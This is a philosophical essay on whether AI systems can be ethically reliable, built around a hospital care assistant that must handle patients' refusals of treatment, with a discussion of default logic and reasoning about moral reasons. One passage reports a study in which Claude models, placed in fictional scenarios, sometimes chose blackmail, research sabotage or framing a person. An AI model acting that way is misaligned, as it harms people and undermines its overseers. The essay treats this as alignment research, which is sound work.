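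Véliz also writes that moral agents feel the pull of the reasons that move them. Semler replies that people often respond to reasons this way, but that this doesn't show every agent must. For Semler, what matters is that the agent can identify what is morally relevant, treat it as counting for or against an act, and change its decision when the reasons change. Semler's claim is about what is possible in principle, and does not imply that any existing machine is a moral agent.

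Some of Véliz's claims about algorithms are also out of date. She writes that we can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it differently. People now change the answers of language models every day by arguing with them, without reprogramming. Véliz could reply that the argument is just another input to which the model responds. But then she would need to explain why a person who changes her mind on hearing an argument is doing something different, and her natural answer is again that the person feels something.

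Another of Véliz's claims is more relevant to the care assistant. James Moor distinguished explicit ethical agents, which can work out what is right and act on it, from full ethical agents, which also have consciousness and free will. Véliz thinks these are a single category, because no agent without sentience can identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them. Her thought experiment cannot support this if responding adequately just means behaving well. A moral zombie behaves exactly as a person does, so a patient would be as safe with a zombie nurse as with the nurse's human double. We would need evidence about real machines to know whether those without feelings will overlook ethical problems.

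In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan defend Moor's distinction. They think a machine without consciousness can represent ethical considerations, judge what those considerations require in a new situation, and act on that judgement. An ordinary cash machine dispenses the right amount of money, as an honest person would, but it has no representation of honesty. By contrast, they describe a car that cannot avoid a crash and swerves towards the lane with fewer pedestrians because it represents maximising happiness as the right thing to do. On their view, such a car acts from ethics, unlike Kant's shopkeeper, who acts merely in accordance with it.

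The car seems a weak example. If its programmers replaced "happiness" with "profit" throughout the code but left the calculation alone, the car would swerve in the same direction, so it isn't clear that the ethical label makes any difference. By Brandom's test, a car would have a better claim to be acting on an ethical judgement if it could infer that injuries matter as well as deaths, and that a lane full of shop dummies should count for nothing.

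### Borrowed judgement

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, agrees with Semler that moral agents need not be conscious. People competently judge which non-human creatures are moral agents without knowing which are conscious, so consciousness is unlikely to be a condition. But Gudmunsen holds that a moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons, and that it must also be autonomous to be responsible for what it does. The thesis argues that artificial agents normally fail to meet both conditions at once, so they are normally not moral agents.

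The care assistant shows how this could happen. Its designers might train it to respond to moral reasons using their own verdicts about thousands of patients. But then it relies on their judgement much as Gary relies on his phone. Gudmunsen holds that a machine which depends on such moral deference is not responsible for its decisions. If the designers instead let it develop its own values, it would be more autonomous, but nothing would ensure that it cared about patients' refusals. Gudmunsen thinks that designers generally cannot make an autonomous agent, although some kinds of design might succeed, and that the most promising route is to let artificial agents evolve.

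Children also take many of their moral beliefs from adults, and Howell thinks they could not become moral agents otherwise. They depend less on adults as they connect these beliefs with their own feelings and reasons. A machine might do something similar if it learned to test what its designers had taught it against other things it knew. Whether it would then be autonomous depends on what responsibility in general requires, which philosophers dispute. Some think that only an agent's present capacities matter, while others think that how the agent acquired them matters too.

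This dispute makes little practical difference to a hospital. Suppose one care assistant evolved and a design team built another, and the two now have identical programs. Gudmunsen's argument might imply that only the evolved system could be responsible for its decisions, but patients would receive the same treatment from either. If a hospital had to choose between evolution and design before development began, it would have good reason to prefer design. Gudmunsen wants artificial moral agents partly because their values might differ from ours and help to correct human theories, but a patient with pneumonia does not want a care assistant for that purpose.

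### Credit and safety

Even if a machine earns no moral credit for respecting the lucid woman's refusal, she is as safe with it as with an equally dependable nurse who acts for the right reasons. Even Purves and colleagues seem to give credit limited importance. They say that there might be nobody to praise if an autonomous weapon did something admirable, but that this seems much less serious than having nobody to blame when it does something terrible.

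But patients may want more than safety. The woman might be hurt to learn that a nurse had respected her refusal only because the ward needed the bed, and her complaint would be about the nurse's attitude. A machine without attitudes gives her no grounds for that complaint, but it cannot show her respect either. And if it wrongly overruled her, she would want somebody to answer for it and be sorry. These are reasons to keep responsible people in charge of the care assistant, but not reasons to think it would make more mistakes than a nurse.

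An example in which the agent is assumed never to err cannot show that the agent is unreliable. But Howell also makes claims about how people like Gary would actually behave, and these do bear on reliability. He expects people who defer to do worse in new cases. For example, someone who has looked up whether it is wrong to hurt animals that cannot reason may not see what follows for animals that have no concept of themselves. Gary could consult the app again, but only if he realised there was something to ask. Howell notes that Gary would need a sophisticated moral sensibility just to recognise a moral matter.

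The care assistant could have the same limitation. Suppose a man who cannot speak turns his face away each time someone brings him a pill, but the nurse records only that he has not yet taken his medicine. The assistant may never treat him as having refused. In that case he would not get what he was owed, even if the assistant made the right decision about every refusal that a nurse entered.

Feelings help people to notice such things. Howell quotes Kant's remark that nature gave us compassion to do what the thought of duty alone might not accomplish. Semler agrees that people without feelings might be slow to recognise a moral problem, but adds that there are other ways to get the relevant information. Semler also notes that feelings can mislead, especially when people's own interests are involved. A nurse might notice the man's gesture because she feels sorry for him, and miss it on a night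 when she is angry with him. A machine would need some other way of noticing the gesture. To find out whether the machine has one, the hospital would have to test it on patients who refuse in ways nobody has described to it.

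## The case for building machines that weigh reasons

A machine care assistant that knew why refusals matter might realise that a man who turns his face away from a pill is refusing it. Advocates of machines that weigh reasons want designers to give them this kind of knowledge. They need to show that machines would be worse without it and that someone can provide it.

### Ends as well as means

Much AI research treats an intelligent machine as one that finds efficient ways to achieve a goal it is given. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the standard model and thinks it is dangerous, because people are bad at stating their goals. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then could not eat. Russell instead proposes a machine that would pursue what people actually want while remaining uncertain what that is, and learn their preferences by watching them.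 Since it might be wrong, it would have an incentive to ask before acting and to let people switch it off.

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, think Russell should have gone further. People sometimes want things that are not worth doing, and a machine that reasons only about how to get what they want cannot tell when this is the case. Wright and Sparks argue that machines will not act in line with moral values until they can also respond to normative reasons for adopting ends. They don't claim that machines could have the kind of freedom Kant thought morality required.

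In *Human-Centered AI* (2023), Sparks and Wright describe Sherlock, an addict who judges that he should stop taking a drug but keeps taking it. A machine that infers his preferences from his behaviour might conclude that he prefers the drug, and help him come to terms with that. Taking into account his preference not to want the drug wouldn't solve the problem, because if rationality is only consistency, the machine could just as well restore consistency by talking him out of wanting to quit. A machine that assumed he was trying to live well would take his judgement more seriously than his habit.

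That assumption is riskier in a hospital. If a care assistant assumed that the woman with pneumonia was aiming at what is good for her, it might decide that she really wants the antibiotic, unless it also counted her refusal as a reason in its own right.

Sparks argues in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that Russell's machine lacks reflective distance, the ability to question its own motivations, which he thinks moral judgement requires. However we describe an act, we can still ask whether it would be right. An act might satisfy everyone's preferences and still be wrong, as when a whole society prefers to keep some people in subservient roles. Sparks thinks evil preferences should count for nothing even if everybody shares them. A program that executes utilitarianism lacks reflective distance, even if utilitarianism is true. So does a program that predicts people's moral judgements, which would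 also preserve the mistakes of its time. Russell's machine is uncertain only about what people want, and enough observation could make it certain. Even then, it should be able to ask whether giving people what they want is right.

A machine that weighs reasons might neglect the work it was built to do. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, imagines that philosophers discover the true moral theory and engineers build it into household robots. A family sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, and it never comes back, because the theory requires it to help the world's poorest people instead. A care assistant that responded to every reason might likewise leave the ward to help them, so its designers would have to decide which reasons it should respond to.

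### Reasons as rules that can lose

Sparks admits that nobody yet knows how to build reflective distance into a machine. Logicians have made more progress on the smaller task of representing conflicting reasons so that a program can work out which prevail. John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) does this with default rules, whose conclusions hold unless something defeats them, and it treats the fact that triggers a rule as the reason. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a review of Horty's later book, also called *Reasons as Defaults*, gives a simple example. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he wasn't. If the rule about Quakers has priority, the program's output is that he was a pacifist.

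Suppose the care assistant has three rules, and the refusal rule ranks above the risk rule:

- **Refusal rule:** if the patient refuses the drug, do not give it.
- **Risk rule:** if going without the drug endangers the patient's life, give it.
- **Delirium rule:** if the patient is delirious, disregard the refusal rule.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, sets out Horty's definitions. A *scenario* is any set of rules that the program might accept. A rule is *triggered* if its "if" clause follows from the facts, together with the conclusions of the accepted rules. It is *conflicted* if those facts and conclusions contradict its own conclusion, and *defeated* if a triggered rule of higher rank contradicts it. A rule is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. The program looks for a *proper*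 scenario, which contains exactly the rules that are binding when the program accepts it:

S = Binding(S)

The lucid woman refuses the drug, and her life is at risk. These facts trigger the refusal rule and the risk rule but not the delirium rule, so there are four scenarios to check.

| Rules accepted | Rules then binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refusal rule | No |
| Refusal rule | Refusal rule | Yes |
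| Risk rule | None | No |
| Both | None | No |

If the program accepts only the risk rule, the higher-ranked refusal rule defeats it. If it accepts both, the rules are conflicted because their conclusions contradict each other. Only the refusal rule on its own forms a proper scenario, so the refusal stands. Without the ranking, the risk rule on its own would also form a proper scenario, and the logic would not determine which rule to follow.

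The delirious man also refuses, and his life is also at risk. But his delirium triggers the third rule, which stops the refusal rule from being triggered, so nothing defeats the risk rule. The only proper scenario contains the delirium rule and the risk rule, so the staff give him the drug.

Philosophers say that the man's delirium undercuts his refusal, meaning that the refusal does not count while he is delirious. The woman's refusal outranks the danger she is in, but that danger still counts in favour of treating her, and it might be a good reason to ask her again in the morning. An engineer could have reached the same two decisions with a top-ranked rule to give delirious patients their drugs. But that rule would also mean forcing a vitamin pill on a delirious patient who could easily do without it. The undercutting rule gives no reason to do this, because his life is not at risk.

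If the man, while he was well, wrote a letter refusing the drug, the engineer can add a rule about such letters and rank it above the risk rule. The care assistant will then leave him untreated, and nobody has to change the other rules.

### A robot that learns its ranking

Somebody still has to supply the rules and the ranking. Dargasz used a design by Baum and others to build a simulated robot that learns them from criticism. The robot has to carry a package across a bridge, and it might knock people off as it crosses. People also sometimes fall into the river, and they drown unless the robot pulls them out.

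At each step the robot receives the layout of its surroundings and a list of labels, such as "person in the water". It combines the labels with its rules, works out which obligations it cannot fulfil together, and looks for a proper scenario. If it finds several, it picks one at random. If the robot has an obligation not to push people, it carries on with its delivery, but a filter blocks any move that seems too likely to push someone. If it has an obligation to rescue someone, it interrupts the delivery and a separate neural network steers it to the person. Dargasz trained these networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

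The robot starts with no rules. When it does something wrong, a "moral judge" names the obligation it violated and the fact that was the reason for that obligation. The robot adds a rule linking the two if it doesn't already have one, and ranks that rule above the ones it has just acted on. The judge could be a person or a committee. In the experiments it was a program, which taught the robot that rescuing people takes priority over not pushing them.

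The robot learned both rules and the ranking within 100 rounds of feedback. In 1,000 test runs, it always delivered the package. Somebody fell into the water in 631 runs, and the robot rescued them each time. It pushed someone off the bridge in 44 runs, the same as the number of runs in which its two obligations conflicted.

Dargasz compared it with an agent that had no rules and maximised a weighted sum of rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing. This agent did better, pushing nobody and completing a rescue in all 874 runs in which somebody needed one. It had learned that there was time to let the bridge clear before going to help. It also went to the spot where a person was about to fall in and waited there.

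Dargasz replies that this agent was exploiting a quirk of one simulation, since the judge had no information about how long a swimmer would last. When the dangerous spot moved, the agent completed a rescue in only 61 of the 791 runs that called for one. But the reason-based robot managed only 99 of 396, because it set out to rescue someone but kept heading for the old spot. Its modular design made the repair easier, as Dargasz had to retrain only the rescue network.

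A further test revealed a more serious weakness. Dargasz repeatedly made the robot's obligations conflict and gave swimmers a 30 per cent chance of drowning at each step. In 1,000 runs, the robot completed 413 rescues and pushed people into the river 450 times. It kept putting rescue first because its reasoning does not include probabilities, which Dargasz acknowledges as a limitation. A care assistant with this design would force an antibiotic on a delirious man even if the drug had only a 1 per cent chance of helping him.

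The robot's reliance on labels is also a problem. In the simulation, it receives a label when somebody is in the water, but a care assistant would have to recognise for itself that a man who turns his face away has refused his pill.

### Ranking and weighing

The agent with the weighted reward did well, but Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that a reward is a poor substitute for a reason. A reason contributes to a verdict without settling it. If you break a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child, you do the right thing, but the promise still explains why you should apologise. There are usually several reasons for and against an act, and they are of different kinds. This information is lost when they are combined into a single number, and it is doubtful that promises and harms can always be added up.

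Knoks and Slavkovik also propose a test for when it makes sense to call a learning agent's behaviour moral. The agent needs a moral reward function separate from the one for its task, and its behaviour is moral if it is part of a strategy that maximises the moral reward. They apply this test to a version of Pac-Man in which the program learned not to eat ghosts. Its designers had mixed the rewards for sparing ghosts with those for scoring points, so there was no separate moral standard to judge it by. Because the test is purely formal, someone still has to choose a good moral function. In another of their examples, the "true ethical utility function" gives a high reward for killing three people, and the test then implies that killing them is right.

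They prefer a system by Rodriguez-Soto and others that ranks several reward functions by importance. But they object that the ranking is fixed, whereas most philosophers think a promise can matter less than someone's welfare in one situation and more in another. Dargasz's robot has the same defect. Horty's logic could fix it, because the ranking itself can be the conclusion of a rule. For example, the care assistant could rank a patient's distress above the benefit of a drug when the benefit is slight, and below it when the drug would save her life.

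But even a flexible ranking is not quite weighing, because under the definitions above, a single higher-ranked rule defeats a lower-ranked one, however many other lower-ranked rules support the same conclusion. A patient's distress, a drug's side effects and a long stay in hospital might together outweigh a moderate risk to her health, even if each matters less than that risk. Nair and Horty (2014) treat the way reasons accrue as a separate topic in *The Logic of Reasons*.

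Numbers make it easy to add up considerations, and designers can keep the considerations separate until the last step. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) divided a constitution, a written statement of principles for a language model, into weighted items and used these to reward models in training. When they changed one weight, the related behaviour changed predictably and largely independently of the others. This lets people see and adjust how much each consideration counts. But people do the weighing here, and the model they train need not represent the considerations separately.

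### Training on explained reasons

Companies that make language models can also give them reasons in ordinary prose. The best evidence that this improves conduct comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional situations that give a model an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things 22 per cent of the time.

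They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted. The rate fell only to 15 per cent. Then they generated new examples using extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still resisted every time, but it usually explained why. Training on these examples cut the rate to about 3 per cent. The results were similar when every set contained exactly 8,000 examples, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

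A smaller set of examples, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, worked just as well. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution more closely. Without that step, the misalignment rate rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent. The model trained on the advice also did better on a broader assessment than the models trained on examples of resisting temptation.

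The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of giving reasons. The most effective instructions also told the assistant to be transparent, to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans. Some of the better examples' effect may therefore have come from expressing these values rather than from giving reasons for them. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. In addition, the "reasoning" in the examples was an explanation addressed to the user, not a record of what caused the decision.

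Other results suggest that explanations are useful but not always necessary. In Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, one Claude model repaired an early version of a stronger one with just over 2,000 examples, built from simple templates or public datasets. The repaired model scored nearly as well as Anthropic's production models. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits also improves behaviour across domains.

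Researchers have found a clearer benefit in reward models, which judge another model's answers during its training. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that training a reward model only on which answer people preferred can make its verdicts agree more often with people's verdicts while its reasons agree less with theirs. Agreement in reasons fell by 3.97 per cent on familiar material and 7.08 per cent on unfamiliar material. Training on people's reasons as well raised it by 12.13 and 1.4 per cent respectively. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measure how often a reward model reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. They found that the quality of its reasons helps predict how well the models trained with it perform, even after accounting for the accuracy of its verdicts.

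Looking only for agreement between what a model says and what it does would be a mistake. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that changing a model's behaviour, the rules it says it follows, or both made the two more consistent. A care assistant that ignored quiet patients could therefore become more consistent by admitting that it ignores them.

### Only tracking features again?

The refusal rule tells the care assistant not to give a drug when a certain feature is present. A sceptic can say that a program executing this rule still only tracks features, even if we call the feature a reason. Adding a component that checks whether the rules are good does not help, because that component would need its own rule for checking, and the sceptic would say the same about that rule. Sparks's objection to programs that execute moral theories also applies here, since Dargasz's robot cannot wonder whether rescuing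 people really should come before not pushing them. Sparks asks what could bring reflection to an end but does not answer.

The best reply is that the nurse faces the same regress. If she had to judge that something was a reason before she could respond to it, and then judge the standard she had used, and so on, she would never act. At some point she just treats the patient's understanding as a reason. If stopping there is a defect in the machine, it is a defect in her too. Naturalists will add that responding to reasons is just tracking features in the right way, but advocates of reason-weighing machines don't have to agree.

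They can argue instead that the rules let a system adjust when the reasons change, and let people check and correct it. Suppose the man's delirium clears overnight and he still refuses the drug. The delirium rule no longer applies, so his refusal counts again, and the care assistant stops the treatment without any retraining. A system that had only learned to treat patients like him might do the same, but nobody could tell by reading its rules. If the care assistant makes a mistake, a nurse can correct it by naming the reason it missed.

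This reply does not give the machine reflective distance. Dargasz's robot accepts whatever its judge tells it, and the learning procedure adds rankings without removing any. If two nurses took turns as judge and disagreed, the care assistant could learn that the refusal rule outranks the risk rule and also the reverse. Each rule would then defeat the other, so by Horty's definitions neither would be binding, and the system would act as if the patient had not refused and was in no danger.

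A better system would detect the contradiction and ask the nurses to resolve it. To do this, it would only need to be able to test some of its rules against others, without a standard outside them all. People often revise their moral views in much the same way, relying on most of them while they question one. A machine that could do this would have some of the distance Sparks wants, though it might still miss an error that all the nurses shared and that none of its other rules contradicted.

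## Whether tracking features works in situations never seen before

Both sides accept that a system can match the right answers on familiar cases. A care assistant that has learned from ten thousand past refusals by patients will probably agree with good nurses about the next ordinary one. They disagree about patients unlike any of the ten thousand. Defenders of feature-tracking expect a well-trained system to keep deciding correctly, because it has learned which features make decisions right. Their opponents think that an agent which does not grasp why the old answers were right cannot tell what would count as deciding the same way in a new case. Ethical reliability includes new situations by definition, so a system that failed in them would not be ethically reliable, even if it had a good record on familiar cases.

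### McDowell's outsider

The opponents' main argument comes from John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979), which is about people, not machines. McDowell says a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require of her. She need not be able to explain it, and may only think of what she does as "the thing to do". This sounds like Railton's definition of ethical sensitivity. But McDowell denies that any set of written rules could capture what she knows, a claim philosophers call uncodifiability. However subtle the rules, a case would eventually turn up in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong, and not because she had changed her mind.

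Moral considerations affect one another. Kindness involves attending to people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that someone else has a right, even though respecting it will upset the person in front of you. To notice when that is so, a kind person needs the sensitivity that makes people fair. Because any consideration can turn up alongside any other, McDowell concludes that the virtues are one complex sensitivity. If he is right, a hospital could not build separate detectors for distress, capacity and risk and expect to get good judgement by adding up their outputs.

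In a later paper McDowell applied a similar thought to single concepts. Two acts cannot differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some ordinary, non-evaluative way, but it doesn't follow that all cruel acts share something that a person could pick out without understanding cruelty. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* discusses McDowell's claim that someone working only with non-evaluative descriptions may therefore be unable to "go on to new cases". Imagine an outsider who watches a slap, a joke, a long silence and a surprise party, and hears which of them were cruel. He can memorise the list, but if only someone who understands cruelty can see what the cruel acts have in common, the list won't help him judge whether another silence is cruel.

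Väyrynen doubts that evaluative concepts are special in lacking a pattern that can be described in other terms. Cases of pain, or beliefs, may have nothing in common physically, yet few philosophers draw dramatic conclusions from that. He also notes that McDowell removes an objection to the idea that evaluative concepts have no non-evaluative pattern, but doesn't argue for the idea itself. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is that they have no such pattern *for all we know*. Applied to machines, the argument may prove too much. If a missing physical pattern stopped a machine from extending the concept of cruelty to new situations, it should also stop it from extending the concepts of pain and belief, but language models apply those words sensibly to new situations all the time.

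### From soldiers' rules to learned examples

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser used uncodifiability to argue against autonomous weapons, in the same paper as their argument about acting for the right reasons. Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) describes the objection this way: engineers would have to program such a weapon to replicate human moral judgement, which they can't do if nobody can write that judgement down as rules. The objection doesn't require all of McDowell's philosophy. Purves and colleagues point out that John Stuart Mill thought every rule of conduct needs exceptions, and that philosophers who base morality on rules still think it takes judgement to tell whether a rule applies.

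Their objection works well against a weapon that follows a written code, but engineers no longer build the most capable systems that way. Graff, who proposed the idea of a functionally moral system, agrees that fixed rules are too rigid and extends the objection to machines that learn. He adds that a machine learning from examples may generalise wrongly because it does not share the human form of life, the background of needs, reactions and practices that lets a child see what an example illustrates.

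McDowell borrows a case from Wittgenstein in which a pupil is taught to "add 2" and correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000. He then writes 1004, 1008, and insists he is doing the same as before. Nothing he wrote up to 1000 revealed the difference. An AI care assistant could similarly agree with its trainers about every patient on the ward, then disagree with them about the first patient who communicates by blinking.

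The case is equally troubling for people, though. A nurse has also shown only a finite number of responses, and McDowell uses the example to attack the idea that some inner mechanism guarantees how a *person* will respond to new situations. We trust the nurse because people with her upbringing have nearly always responded as we would. A machine's different origin and shorter record are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that it will go wrong.

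### When the truth has gaps

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given a reason for optimism about models that learn from incomplete and partly false data. True things are connected, he says, whereas lies don't fit in with everything else. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, examines this idea and asks whether it holds for ethics.

Truths are systematic, in Queloz's sense, if they are consistent and support one another, so that you can infer some from others. He illustrates this with a three-by-three grid containing a single x. If you know that the x is not in the first row, the third row or the right-hand square of the middle row, you can work out, without being told, that it is not in the right-hand column. A model could fill gaps in its training data in the same way, and could reject a false statement because it clashed with many true ones. Geographical truths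 are systematic in this sense. If you know that New York is east of San Francisco, you can infer that San Francisco is west of New York.

Queloz thinks that truths about values largely cannot be inferred from one another. Value pluralists hold that there are many separate values and that they conflict, so the right answer to one conflict may not follow from the right answers to others. Suppose the care assistant knows that it is right to give a delirious man an antibiotic although it will distress him for a minute. It cannot infer from this how much distress would be too much to cause him when giving a drug that slightly lowers the risk of a stroke. If nobody has settled that case, other truths about values may not settle it either. Queloz concludes that models will find it harder to learn ethics comprehensively than geography, and that people should leave less of their practical thinking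 to them.

His argument doesn't require ethics to be chaotic, and some inferences do work. For example, if deafness does not remove a patient's right to refuse, neither does blindness. The harder it is for a machine to infer the answer to a moral conflict, the harder it is for the nurse too. And where two values conflict and neither prevails, both choices may be permissible, so an ethically reliable machine need only avoid the options that are clearly wrong. Queloz has a good answer to this last point, since he thinks a human being should make hard choices. On the ward, that would usually be the patient. A care assistant could meet his concern by recognising such cases and handing them over, but then it would have to recognise hard cases it had never met.

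### The signature and the consent

A system can also fail in new situations because it has learned a proxy. Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a workshop draft, holds that designers generally choose proxies deliberately. They want something evaluative, such as the best candidate for a job, but give the machine a non-evaluative target, such as resemblance to people the company hired before. In one of the draft's examples, an algorithm chose which American patients should get extra care by predicting what their care would cost. Black patients tended to receive less care unless they were much sicker, so their predicted costs understated their needs, and the algorithm left out more than half of the Black patients it should have chosen. Chang thinks that no single proxy can stand in for a value across a wide range of circumstances, and that machines should process information about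 values directly.

An example with invented numbers shows why a proxy is hard to notice. Suppose a hospital has the care assistant check whether patients have validly consented to an operation. On the first ward, a signed form matches valid consent in 980 of 1,000 cases. One system has learned to go by the form, so it is wrong about 20 patients. Another has learned to recognise consent itself from what patients say and do, but it misjudges 2 per cent of them, which is also 20 patients, so the two systems have the same score.

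On a new ward, all 1,000 patients have signed the consent form, but 300 signed under pressure from relatives or staff, which makes their consent invalid. The other 700 consented freely. The system that relies on the form is now wrong about 300 patients. The other system would be wrong about 20 if it were as accurate as before, but it might do worse, because pressure may be harder to detect than confusion. Even if it missed a quarter of the pressured patients and misjudged 2 per cent of the rest, it would make 75 + 14 = 89 mistakes.

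| | Errors on the first ward | Errors on the new ward |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the form | 20 (2%) | 300 (30%) |
| Tracks consent, equally well on both wards | 20 (2%) | 20 (2%) |
| Tracks consent, but misses a quarter of pressured patients | 20 (2%) | 89 (8.9%) |

The first ward's data barely distinguish a system that tracks the form from one that tracks consent. Even if the second system never misjudged consent, the two would disagree in only 20 cases out of 1,000. If the hospital tested both on 50 more patients from that ward, the chance that they would agree on all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. Training that rewards correct answers has the same problem, because a system that already goes by the form would gain at most two percentage points in accuracy by learning what consent is, and the form is much easier to read.

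Chang's remedy is harder than it sounds, because giving the machine information about consent itself would require someone to label which patients had consented, and a tired nurse might label them by looking at the form. Still, the example supports part of what McDowell's followers say. Someone who understands why consent matters knows that pressure undermines it and would look for pressure on the new ward, while a system that had learned only the form has no basis for that search. The example does not show that a machine could never learn the better feature, since the second and third rows of the table also describe machines.

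### The reply from learned models

Defenders of feature-tracking can accept that nobody will ever write down the rules of morality, since machines recognise faces even though nobody has written down the rules for that either. A language model starts by learning to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. Queloz reports that after the words "the best type of pet is a", GPT-3.5 gave "dog" a probability of 59.49 per cent and "horse" 0.72 per cent, figures that nobody had programmed. As it gets better at such predictions, a model may come to represent a good deal about what the text describes, including what people think is cruel and why.

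This matters for McDowell's argument because a language model has more to go on than the outsider he describes. The outsider has only non-evaluative descriptions and a list of verdicts, while the model was trained on a great many sentences in which people call acts cruel, deny it, apologise, make excuses and explain. If understanding cruelty requires familiarity with how the concept connects to others, the model has had plenty of opportunity to acquire it. Graff could rightly object that reading about a form of life is not the same as sharing one. But a follower of McDowell would then have to say which new cases we should expect a well-read outsider to get wrong.

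People, too, learn moral concepts from a limited number of examples, using eyes and ears that register only light and sound. So there must be some way to reach correct verdicts about new cases from ordinary features, even if no one can state it. A learner needs a tendency to generalise from examples in roughly the way people do. Experiments can test whether a given machine has that tendency.

Some philosophers also worry that developers usually begin training with moral values and assume the result will carry over to other kinds of value. That assumption is doubtful because moral values don't always outweigh the others. A slightly rude remark, for example, may be worth making if it greatly improves someone's life. If a cook refuses a drug because it would take away her sense of taste, a system trained only on harm, honesty and fairness might treat her reason as trivial and so misjudge a partly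 moral decision. Training on a broader range of values might help, but developers would then have to take a view on many more questions.

### Finding what matters among the noise

Most tests of language models make the task easy. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 66 used fixed sets of cases, which newer models may have seen in training. Only one required models to extract the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model could detect that it needed more information.

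Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, first gave six models 12 cases from published collections. Members of the public compared the models' answers with ordinary people's answers, without knowing which was which, and four of the six models did significantly better at identifying the morally important features. To make the test harder, the researchers then used 12 new cases that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. No model did significantly better than ordinary people on these cases, and three did significantly worse.

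The differences were modest. The analysis gives each system a score, β, and the system's chance of beating the human answer in a single comparison is 1/(1 + e^−β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the worst score on the new cases, −0.35, which gives it a chance of about 41 per cent. GPT-4o had the best score on the old cases, 0.33, or about 58 per cent. The researchers had picked the best of several human answers for each case, so the human answers were not typical. Professional philosophers, who took part in the second experiment, did no better than the public.

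Those models are now far behind the best. In July 2026 much the same group published a larger study with a more favourable result, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They had eight newer models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then list them again after adding an emotional story, a set of irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation. A separate program scored how similar in meaning the two lists were. Average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, whereas lists for two unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. A much smaller and weaker model often scored no higher with these additions than it would have for unrelated cases, so the test can detect failure.

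The noise often changed how many features a model listed, and the similarity score may be too coarse to show whether that mattered. Kilov and Guyot's group also warn that stability is not enough, since a model that gave the same vague list every time would look perfectly stable. Their comparison with unrelated cases helps to detect such a model, because its lists for unrelated cases would be just as similar.

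A bigger limitation is that adding noise to a case doesn't necessarily make it new. A language model wrote the cases, and the researchers kept those whose wording most clearly expressed a recognised moral theme. Adding a paragraph about the weather to a story about betrayal tests whether a model gets distracted, not whether it can recognise a kind of betrayal that nobody has described. Someone also has to decide beforehand which details are irrelevant. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) picked the emotional stories in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* from an existing database and drew a gloomier conclusion about the models. They admit that what counts as irrelevant depends heavily on context. McDowell would say that designing the test takes moral judgement.

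### Where coherence runs out

Seth Lazar, who worked on both studies, takes an optimistic view in his essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* He writes that moral sensitivity in written cases "basically seems solved", unless the test is too weak to reveal the remaining failures. He also says that models are better than people, including philosophers, at identifying what is morally relevant. That claim goes beyond the two studies, since the larger one had no human participants and the smaller one found no such advantage on its noisy cases. But Lazar has other evidence that models have a lot of moral knowledge. On an earlier benchmark, which marked models' moral analyses against criteria written by philosophers, the best models scored between 60 and 70 per cent. When Lazar's group asked models to write criteria, as the philosophers had, instead of analyses, their score rose as high as 89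 per cent.

Lazar is much less confident about unfamiliar cases, and one of the group's experiments suggests why. The researchers took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, steadily increasing some good or bad feature. For instance, the versions might vary how many people a policy would help. Models then chose between each version and 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent values should choose better versions more often. A model tested before alignment training scored 10 per cent for coherence, while the best finished models scored between 70 and 80 per cent. Models were more coherent on subjects closer to their alignment training.

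Lazar suggests that alignment training brings out one of the many characters a model could imitate, and that the model may revert to a mix of them in situations unlike its training material. This is still a hypothesis, and the models were choosing between rather arbitrary statements. But the result is close to what McDowell's followers would predict, because the models are more orderly where they have had examples. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, reports a similar criticism by Raphaël Millière, who thinks that current training produces only "shallow alignment". On his view, it reinforces surface habits, such as refusing certain requests, but not the reasoning needed to resolve a new conflict between honesty and avoiding harm.

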